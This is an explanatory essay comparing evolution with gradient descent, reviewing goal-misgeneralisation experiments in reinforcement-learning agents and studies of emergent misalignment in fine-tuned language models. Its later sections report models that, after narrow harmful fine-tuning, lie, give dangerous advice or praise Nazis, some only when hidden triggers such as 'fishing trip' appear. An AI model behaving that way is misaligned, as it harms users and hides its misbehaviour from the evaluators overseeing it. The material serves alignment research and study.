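Natural selection requires variation within a population, whereas gradient descent can improve a single network. Because a population drifts across genotypes of equal fitness, some members may already be one mutation away from something useful when conditions change. A single network has only one set of weights at a time. Developers can train several networks from different starting points, but in ordinary training these networks don't compete.

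The arrival of the frequent still applies despite this difference, because a single search also tends to find a large target before a small one. Survival of the flattest does not carry over directly. SGD also favours flat regions, but it does so without eliminating competing networks.

### How each search changes its own variation

The equation biologists use to predict the response to selection, the Lande equation, looks much like the equation for training:

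$$\frac{d\bar{\mathbf{x}}}{dt}=G\,\nabla F(\bar{\mathbf{x}})$$

Here **x̄** is the vector of the population's average traits, ∇*F* is the direction in which fitness rises fastest, and *G* describes how much each trait varies and how the traits vary together. Suppose height and weight each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. Selection for height alone then raises weight by 0.8 units for every unit it adds to height. The kernel *K* plays the same role in a network, where correcting the output on one example also changes the outputs on others.

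Both *G* and *K* can change during the search. If evolution tends to reorganise genomes so that useful mutations become more common, it increases evolvability, the capacity to produce useful variation. For example, a plant's environment might switch between wet and dry every 1,000 generations, with each climate favouring a different combination of leaves and roots. A lineage in which one mutation changes both traits might adapt 100 generations sooner than one that needs two mutations. If poorly adapted plants are 5% less fit, the faster lineage's average advantage is 0.05 × 100/1,000, or 0.5% per generation.

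But direct selection for evolvability is probably weak. The flexible lineage gains nothing between switches, and a constant 0.5% loss of fitness would cancel its advantage. In sexual species, reshuffling also separates a gene that improves variation from the useful variants it helped produce. Evolvability may more often be a by-product of other changes. For example, an extra copy of a gene can persist because it does little harm, and later acquire a new function.

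In networks, the kernel can change without any competition between lineages. For example, a tiny network might compute *a*₁*b*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂*x*₂ from two features. It can adjust its response to feature *i* at a speed proportional to *a*<sub>*i*</sub>² + *b*<sub>*i*</sub>². If all four parameters start at 0.1, this sum is 0.02 for both features. If the network then learns to respond only to the first feature, and *a*₁ and *b*₁ rise to 1, the sum for that feature becomes 2. The network can now adjust its response to the first feature a hundred times faster than before, while the speed for the second has not risen. Early training may therefore make some goals much quicker to learn later, if those goals depend on features that the network already uses.

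Erden and Faltings object that gradient descent doesn't renew variation as living things do. A growing brain produces too many connections and then prunes the weaker ones, and it can do this locally. They argue that a network starts with a large stock of random weight patterns, that training selects among them, and that new variation then disrupts what the network has learned. This would explain why networks often forget old tasks when they learn new ones. But training can create useful variation, such as the many improvements that Gan and Isola found close to pretrained weights. Those changes often harmed other tasks, however, which supports the objection about disruption.

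### Simplicity from selection alone

Simplicity in evolution could come from selection as well as from random mutation. Rappeport and Nitzan (2025) found in *Fitness and Overfitness* that selection can limit complexity in a model without mutation. They used the replicator equation, in which a type's share of the next generation is proportional to its present share times its fitness. Bayes' rule has the same form, with the prior in place of the present share and the fit to the evidence in place of fitness.

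Each type in the model is a function that turns a cue, such as the temperature, into a trait. A type's complexity is its number of adjustable parameters, up to nine. Its fitness depends on how close the trait is to the ideal response, plus some noise. In any one generation, the fittest type was usually among the most complex, but which type it was tended to change, because each had matched the noise or that generation's cue. Rappeport and Nitzan call this "overfitness", after overfitting in machine learning. In the long run, the types that prevailed were usually about as complex as the ideal response, even though complexity did not directly reduce fitness.

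To see why, compare the growth of whole groups of types:

$$\text{group growth}=\text{fitness of best member}\times\frac{\text{its share of the group now}}{\text{its share next generation}}$$

Suppose the best member of a complex group has a fitness of 0.99, and its share of the group rises from 1% to 2%. The group's growth factor is 0.495, because most of its members have low fitness. In a simpler group, the best member might have a fitness of 0.9 and its share might rise from 50% to 52%. That group's growth factor is about 0.87, so the simpler group gains on the complex one.

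Simple groups also did well at first, before selection had made the best complex types common. When the environment changed often enough, this early advantage became permanent. Training on tasks that keep changing might likewise favour simpler solutions, but that is speculative. The evolutionary model reweights thousands of ready-made candidates, while gradient descent modifies one network. The evolutionary model also equates complexity with the number of parameters, but very large networks often learn simple functions.

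### Evolution as a forecast of AI goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that current methods would make superhuman AI catastrophic, rest part of their case on human evolution. Natural selection applied a simple criterion, the spread of genes, over a vast period, yet it produced people who care about other things and do not generally try to spread their genes. Many use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to expect better from gradient descent.

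Quintin Pope replies that the comparison confuses two levels. Evolution selected genes that built a brain with innate rewards and a way of learning, and the brain then acquired values from experience. Gradient descent changes an AI's cognition directly, so Pope considers learning within a human lifetime a closer match. People's values tend to resemble what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably wouldn't want a world without them, even if that person became far more powerful. Pope does not claim that people simply pursue reward. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a relative.

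Pope also argues that evolution could not have made our ancestors value genetic fitness, because none of them had the concept, so selection had no individuals who valued it to favour. A language model can learn from its training text what its developers want, so this obstacle is much smaller for AI. But the model also learns about cheating, flattery and many other things that might earn reward, and knowing what its developers want doesn't guarantee that training will make that its goal.

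Human evolution shows that selection for one thing can produce agents that pursue another. But a single species can't show how often this happens, especially since evolution differs from gradient descent in so many ways. Human learning offers billions of cases, but people share much the same innate rewards, which developers do not copy. Pope at first gave human learning about 60% of the weight in predicting AI values and evolution about 4%, and later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

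Selective breeding is an alternative to the comparisons with natural selection and the human brain. A breeder chooses the animals' surroundings and which behaviour to favour, much as a developer chooses the training data and the reward. Neither of the other two processes gives anyone that much control. The results with dogs are fairly encouraging. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Gradient descent may do better, because it doesn't depend on helpful mutations arising and can work with concepts that dogs lack.

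But breeders could judge dogs in the homes and fields where they would live, and could correct their mistakes over many generations. Developers want models to behave well in situations they have not been able to test. Breeders have also never produced a dog more capable than its owner. A vastly more intelligent dog might still love human company but prefer to replace its owners with people who played with it all day.

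## Experiments on the goals of reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers can use small agents in games and mazes to test directly how inductive bias affects goals. They train an agent in a setting where two goals earn the same reward, then rearrange the objects and record which goal the agent pursues. Training takes minutes or hours, so they can repeat it with different rewards, levels or starting parameters.

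### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the phenomenon. Its best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it usually ran past the coin.

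This is goal misgeneralisation. The agent competently pursues an unintended goal when it is out of distribution, meaning in kinds of situations absent from training. Pursuing either this goal or the intended one earned reward in training. An agent that kept falling into pits on the new levels would instead have lost competence.

An agent that runs right will sometimes touch the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When it missed a coin, it kept moving right.

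Because the training levels all ended at a wall, the agent could also have learned to reach the wall rather than to go right. The agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through and away from the spot where the critic's estimates were highest. The same reward had produced two different proxies for the coin, moving right in the actor and the end wall in the critic.

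In another game, the agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn such goals because keys provide more frequent feedback than chests.

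They argue that nearly every real task contains proxies like these, so whether an agent learns one depends mostly on its inductive biases. But these experiments did not measure those biases or predict which proxy an agent would learn.

### How much contrary evidence an agent needs

Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of it, and higher percentages helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within only the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to later pursue coins anywhere in a level.

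The smallest non-zero share that Langosco and colleagues tried was 2%, but some games need more. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three similar maze games and varied the share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from a proxy. In one game, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. Standard training needed the cheese to be away from the dish in about 1% of levels, but away from the corner in about 10%. A version of the keys-and-chests game also needed about 10% of levels to distinguish the goal from the proxy.

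These requirements are high compared with the kitchen example, where thirteen informative episodes were enough to outweigh a prior of a million to one. They are higher because standard training maximises average reward. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most about 1% of the available reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that such an agent can count as nearly optimal whenever the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the shortfall in reward that training tolerates. Their theorem shows that the wrong goal can survive training, but inductive bias still affects whether it does.

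They also tested a method that searches for levels with high regret, where the agent's reward falls furthest short of the best achievable, and trains on those more often. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the method trains it more often on the levels that reveal its mistake. In the corner game, every version of the method worked when only 1% of the original levels were distinguishing. The best version worked in all three games at every non-zero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000, but it used exact calculations of the best achievable reward. With estimates instead, the same search method did worse than standard training in the keys-and-chests game. If no distinguishing levels exist, the method can't select any unless the level-editing software can create them.

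### An agent with two goals

Some of these agents go to the corner only some of the time. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in a 5 × 5 region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent went to it in some mazes and to the corner in others.

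Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at a fork. They predicted the agent's choice from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese along the path. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4%. The straight-line distance helped predict the choice even after they accounted for the distance along the path. The agent therefore seemed more drawn to the cheese when it looked close, even if the path to it was long.

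They also found eleven channels in the network that tracked the position of the cheese. They could often send the agent to a different part of the maze by changing one number in one of these channels, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. The agent sometimes ignored the altered position, as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

This agent does not consistently reach either the cheese or the corner, so in that sense neither is its goal. Its behaviour is still partly predictable, but only by taking into account the circumstances that favour each destination. Testing it in only a few mazes could easily have suggested that it had only one goal.

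### Colour, shape and the random seed

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. This looks like a bias towards colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated the agent's choice of the gem over the line by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. They first noticed that the original game shrank its images so much that the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The agent may often have chosen the gem because it could not see the line.

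They fixed this problem and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting parameters and the levels it trains on. Most of the agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem.

The explanation seems to lie in how computers represent colour. An image consists of separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. The training reward did not favour either the red or the green channel, so an agent could learn to find a yellow line using one or both. An agent that relies on green can detect a green line but may miss a red one, so it appears to prefer shape in one test and colour in the other.

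Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by removing the patterned backgrounds and offering each agent a red line and a green line. An agent's choice between the lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so something else must also affect that preference. Another 100 agents trained on a red line against a black background. The line was visible in only one channel, so these agents should all have used that channel. Yet when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly, and the researchers could not explain why.

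Some preferences were very rare. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Someone who had trained only a few of these agents would probably have missed this one.

Random seeds also matter for a simulated robot that has to choose among targets. *From Vision to Decision* (2026) reports that the robot favoured the first, second or third target in its list of inputs, seemingly depending only on the network's random starting parameters. Training partly corrected this preference, but only after the researchers limited the robot's speed.

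### One goal after another

These experiments show that training can favour an unintended goal, but they don't show how to predict which one. Brown and Young tried to predict this for the maze agents whose preferences could depend on the order of training.

The mazes are grids of 8 × 8 squares, and each object covers 16 × 16 pixels. In the basic version, each maze contains one object. The agent earns 1 for reaching it and loses 0.1 for every other move, so shorter routes earn more. The twelve possible goals combine three colours (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring).

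Brown and Young trained twelve agents on one goal each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy on a different red or black object. This gave 96 agents with two stages of training, or 108 including the original twelve. For their predictive model, they added 190 agents that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, for a total of 298.

Each agent was tested on every pair of 24 objects, including a new colour and two new shapes, which made 276 kinds of test maze. In this test, one score per object predicted 89.7% of the held-back preferences, excluding near-ties.

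Shape generally affected these preferences more than colour did, and the cross had the strongest effect. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had the least effect, probably because the maze walls were also black.

This result seems to contradict the 89% preference for colour that Langosco and colleagues reported, but the two are compatible if agents rely on whichever feature is easier to make out. An object in their largest mazes covered only one to four pixels after the image had shrunk, so its shape was hard to see. Together, the results do not support a general rule that networks prefer either colour or shape.

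Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds at the end, although the second stage never rewarded them.

When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also limited what the agent learned in the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross had a stronger preference for red but a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained only on the red cross. Its preference for red already led it to the new goal. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, in which one feature slows the learning of another. It would also explain the order effects, which were strong only when the goals shared a feature.

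### A model of how preferences build up

Brown and Young's model predicts an agent's choices from its training history. It represents each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each of four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and zeros elsewhere. Ten adjustable numbers, **w**, stand in for the 4.8 million parameters of the real network. The value of an object is

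$$V(\phi)=\phi\cdot S\mathbf{w}$$

Here *S* is the saliency matrix, a table that determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how far training on one feature affects another. If a maze contains objects *a* and *b*, the probability that the agent reaches *a* first is

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{V_a}}{e^{V_a}+e^{V_b}+1}$$

The 1 in the denominator represents the possibility that the agent reaches neither object in time.

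To simulate a stage of training, the model changes **w** by gradient ascent so that the agent becomes more likely to reach its goal. It also gives a small bonus for uncertainty, with weight τ, which stops the goal's value from growing forever. The two effects balance when the value reaches 1/τ. If the maze contains only the goal, the result of a full stage of training is approximately

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}}=\mathbf{w}+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot S\mathbf{w}}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^{2}}\,S^{T}\phi$$

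The numerator is the gap between the goal's current value and its target. The formula closes this gap with the smallest possible change to **w**, by projecting **w** onto the set of points where the goal's value is 1/τ.

For example, suppose 1/τ = 2, all the values start at zero, and *S* is the identity matrix, so that every feature is equally salient and none affects another. Training on a red cross has to raise its value from 0 to 2, and it divides the increase equally between "red" and "cross". If the second goal is a red ring, the ring already has a value of 1 because it is red, so training only has to add another 1, which it divides equally between "red" and "ring".

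| | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of red cross | Value of red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on the red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| After training on the red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The agent ends up valuing its first goal more than its second. Given both objects, it would choose the red cross in about 62% of the cases where it reached either, even though the second stage of training rewarded only the ring. Reversing the stages gives the ring a value of 2.5 and the cross a value of 2. If the second goal were a blue ring instead, that ring would start with a value of zero, both goals would finish at 2, and the order would not matter.

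Psychologists have seen the same pattern in animals and call it blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the tone already predicts the food. Brown and Young drew on a standard model of this kind of learning.

In the real agents, some features were more salient than others. The table *SS*ᵀ measures how much training on one feature raises the value of another, much as the kernel *K* measures how correcting one output moves the others. The fitted entries for each feature paired with itself are 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. With feature values starting at zero, training on a red cross would put about 67% of the object's value on "cross" and 33% on "red". For a red diamond, 56% would go to "red". Training on a black cross would put about 87% on "cross", so an agent trained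 this way to seek black objects would mostly seek crosses.

Some effects between features are negative. For example, training on a cross lowers the value of rings. Training on a diamond, however, raises the value of circles, perhaps because diamonds and circles look similar at low resolution.

### How well the forecasts work

The model uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents: 55 entries in *S*, the value of τ and a starting value for **w**. Brown and Young compared it with several alternatives. The loss in the table below measures the mismatch between predicted and observed choices, and is zero for a perfect prediction.

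| Model | Loss on all agents | Loss on two-stage agents after fitting only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of training | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Adds effects for combinations of features, but no confusion between features | 0.161 | 0.201 |
| No confusion between features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome equal odds | 0.368 | 0.378 |

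Brown and Young also fitted feature values directly to each agent's observed choices, which gave a loss of 0.125, the lowest possible for any model that adds up separate feature values. The full model closes 89% of the gap between the loss from equal odds and this minimum, the order-blind model closes 88%, and the model that uses only the last stage closes 67%. Knowing all the goals that an agent trained on is therefore much more useful than knowing only the last one, but knowing their order adds little on average.

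One reason may be that order rarely matters in this collection of agents. By design, only 40 of the first 108 agents trained on two different goals that shared a feature, and 12 had only one training stage. Order matters more in the harder test in the right-hand column, where the full model forecast two-stage agents without any in its training data. Brown and Young also acknowledge that their model may not fully capture the order effects they observed. A small average effect can still matter to a developer whose training stages have different goals that share a feature.

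These losses may understate how hard it is to predict which of two objects an agent will choose, because part of the model's success comes from predicting how often an agent reaches neither. When Brown and Young left out those failures, the full model identified the preferred object in 79% of clear cases, and the model that used only the last stage did so in 72%. Both figures come from the same agents used to fit the models.

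The results are good evidence that researchers can measure inductive bias in some agents and use it to forecast the goals of others. A model fitted only to one-stage agents made useful predictions about two-stage agents. But the measured biases reflect what stands out in the image, such as a cross against black walls. The designer's intention affects the forecast only through the choice of training goals. Better forecasts could help a designer choose those goals, but the bias itself gives no reason to expect the agent to learn the goal the designer intended.

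The study covers only one network architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and each agent had a single random seed. Brown and Young argue that the many similar combinations of goals partly make up for the single seed. That helps with estimating average effects. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments show that changing the seed alone can change an agent's preferences, so a good forecast for a type of training could still be wrong about a particular agent.

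The mazes also suit a model that adds up separate features, because every object combines one colour and one shape. Many goals do not split into separate features this way. For example, an agent that should open a door for residents but not for burglars cannot value door-opening the same in every case. Brown and Young hope to extend their approach to language models, which also train in several stages, but those models' goals don't come with a predefined list of ten features.

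## Evidence from language models

Unlike the maze agents, which started with random parameters, a language model has usually learned from a vast amount of human text before anyone tries to give it a goal. Developers then change its behaviour by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning often changes the pretrained parameters only slightly, so the prior comes mainly from pretraining, as it did in Gan and Isola's experiments. The same architecture pretrained on different text could favour quite different behaviours.

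This makes the contribution of gradient descent hard to isolate. In the earlier example with two weights, gradient descent ended at the solution closest to its starting point. If fine-tuning works similarly, gradient descent favours solutions near the pretrained network, but pretraining determines which solutions those are.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it and published their results in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. The fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński,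 Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). About 20% of its answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned (harmful or hostile to people), while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model. One learned from the same requests paired with secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect. Whether the code implies that the assistant has bad intentions seems to matter.

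A model could fit the training data by learning to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before, or by learning to be harmful in general, much as the simulated kitchens were consistent with both the sink goal and the window goal. The models learned to be harmful in general. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this result.

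The effect also occurs with training data other than code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Every set of bad advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code did, and subtle errors caused slightly more than obvious ones.

However, a model that gives harmful answers a fifth of the time does not consistently bring about any particular outcome. These experiments show that training on narrow data can change a model's behaviour broadly, but they do not show that the model acquired a stable harmful goal.

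### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

Many of these experiments use low-rank adapters, a cheap method of fine-tuning. The original table of weights *W*₀ stays fixed, and training adjusts two thin tables, *A* and *B*:

$$W=W_0+AB$$

The rank is the number of columns in *A*. For a table with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts about 26 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter adjusts 10,240.

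In 2025, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues made Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, broadly misaligned by training rank-1 adapters on only nine layers. They averaged the model's internal activity during misaligned answers and subtracted the average during aligned answers. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activity. Adding it to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and removing it from misaligned models largely restored good behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the directions from models trained on different data had cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

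The team then tried to teach a model to give bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an online write-up of this work, describes training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. When good advice on other subjects was added, the model still became broadly misaligned with only a sixth of the data being bad advice. With smaller shares, it learned neither behaviour well.

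The researchers succeeded in confining the bad advice to medicine by penalizing KL divergence on questions outside medicine. KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. So the network could represent giving bad advice only about medicine, but did not acquire this behavior under ordinary training.

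The researchers found that the broad solution reached a lower training loss than the narrow one with a smaller change to the parameters, and that random noise damaged it less. When they removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training, the model reverted to the broad solution. We would expect these results if gradient descent favours solutions that are close to the pretrained network and fit the data well.

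Oddly, general harmfulness fits the medical data better than a rule about medicine does. One of the researchers suggested that the narrow model has to recognise medical questions, and that cross-entropy loss penalises its rare failures heavily. Suppose a broadly misaligned model gives every training answer a probability of 0.9, so that its average loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. A narrow model might give the answer a probability of 0.95 on the 98% of questions it recognises as medical, but only 0.01 on the rest. Its average loss is higher, at about 0.142, even though it does better on nearly every question. A commenter objected that language models recognise medical questions easily and could treat doubtful cases as medical. The team had not yet tested the explanation.

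Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they have not used them to predict a new case. They also ran no pretraining experiments, so they can't explain why pretraining makes general misalignment so easy to learn.

### Whether training settings change the outcome

A different way of running gradient descent might reach a better solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules, which set how the step size changes during training. Some schedules reduced the step size smoothly, while others repeatedly raised it again, which might help a network escape one solution and find another.

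They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had equal or lower training loss than the other and also behaved clearly better on unrelated questions. They found no meaningful examples. The largest apparent advantage shrank as they added more test questions, which suggests it was mostly noise. Across models and datasets, lower training loss usually went with more misalignment.

This is evidence that the schedule doesn't matter much in this setting. It is only weak evidence about optimisers in general, because the experiment used one model and one dataset and trained only adapters. Zhang and colleagues also note that the different schedules may never have led to meaningfully different solutions.

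The size of the adapter can strongly affect whether fine-tuning makes a model misaligned. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that rank-1 adapters trained on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B strongly misaligned, but the misalignment rate fell close to zero as the rank rose to 64. Higher-rank models also answered more questions with code, but this does not explain the drop, because the misaligned share of coherent prose answers also fell, from 15.8% to 3.1%. The 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions had misalignment rates of about 2% or less at every rank. Tightly limiting how the network can change may therefore lead at least some models to generalize more broadly from their training data.

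### Whether different models learn the same broad lesson

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that every narrow dataset strengthens the same general tendency to misbehave. If they all did, developers could monitor that tendency. The researchers extracted misalignment directions from versions of Olmo, another open model. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the medical model cut its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%.

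The format of the data seems to explain part of the difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average. The high similarities that Soligo and colleagues reported may therefore be typical of datasets with similar formats.

Li and colleagues also predicted where a fine-tuned model would misbehave. They ran training examples and 822 prompts from real users through the original model and measured how far each prompt's internal activity was from the average for the training examples. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind, so fine-tuning did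 more than activate a general evil character.

The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the result from the best layer of the network. Zhang and colleagues made predictions for individual questions, and the model's internal activity before fine-tuning explained about 20% to 50% of the variation. This still supports the view that the starting network helps determine how what a model learns in fine-tuning spreads.

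Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared starting networks more directly. They fine-tuned eight open models on the same thirteen datasets with the same procedure, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. If a behaviour's rate was *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ afterwards, its score was

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

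For example, a rise from 20% to 60% is half of the possible increase, so it scores 0.5. The average score over behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero.

Since the data and the training procedure were the same, the starting networks must account for most of this range. But they differ in more than their pretraining. The Qwen model has an unusual architecture, and the adapters left parts of it untouched, which may be why it hardly changed. Ministral lost 6.67 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Each combination also had only one random seed.

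### How fragile the measurements are

Most studies of emergent misalignment ask a few open-ended questions and have another language model grade the answers. Domingues and colleagues found that these grades show roughly how much a model has changed, but not what has changed. Models trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions, although their discrimination score had risen by 0.18.

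Researchers had disagreed about whether mixing harmless examples into the training data prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), a study of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, attributes much of the disagreement to the length of the test prompts. Longer prompts substantially changed the measured rates of misalignment, so a remedy that appears to work on the usual short questions may be less effective in practice.

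In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training could reverse the damage. Most of this rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length.

Harmless data can also produce similar rates of misaligned answers. *Position*, a critique of research on misaligned models, reports that 5.88% of a model's coherent answers counted as misaligned after it was fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic preferences. Another team had reported 4.01% after training on insecure code. Some of the misalignment these tests detect may therefore come from a general disruption of the model's earlier safety training rather than from learning to be harmful.

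### Misbehaviour that hides behind triggers

Adding good examples to the training data can make a model look safe on standard questions while it stays misaligned in other contexts, which Dubiński and colleagues call conditional misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

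The effect was larger with insecure code. GPT-4o models trained on a mix of insecure code and helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0% for the model trained on 90% insecure code and 22.3% for one trained on only 20%.

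Dubiński and colleagues also found some misalignment after training GPT-4.1 on one of Betley's original controls, insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes. The model behaved well on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect.

The results make sense if what matters is which lessons the data can distinguish. Ordinary recipes are evidence against being harmful everywhere, but not against being harmful whenever fish come up, because none of them involves fish. The CoinRun agents improved greatly when just 2% of their levels had the coin somewhere other than the end. A small amount of data that resembles the harmful examples but shows good behaviour in the same context may help more than a large amount of other good data.

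Training on helpful conversation after the harmful training helped much more. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was about 0.4% with the coding instruction and close to zero without it. Still, tests that don't resemble the training data could miss remaining misalignment. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), for example, researchers trained six models on equal amounts of bad advice and ordinary chat, and only one showed significant misalignment on the usual questions. They did not test for triggers, so it is unclear whether the other five had them.

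### Changing what the model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, whereas fine-tuning experiments start from a pretrained network. They varied only the training text about AI. They suspected that a model trained on many stories about treacherous machines would be more likely to behave treacherously when told it was an AI.

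The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. They had written the synthetic documents to match some of these scenarios but not the others.

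| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices in matched scenarios | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

These models shared an architecture and a training method, so the large differences must come mainly from the text. Only the good examples also affected scenarios they did not match.

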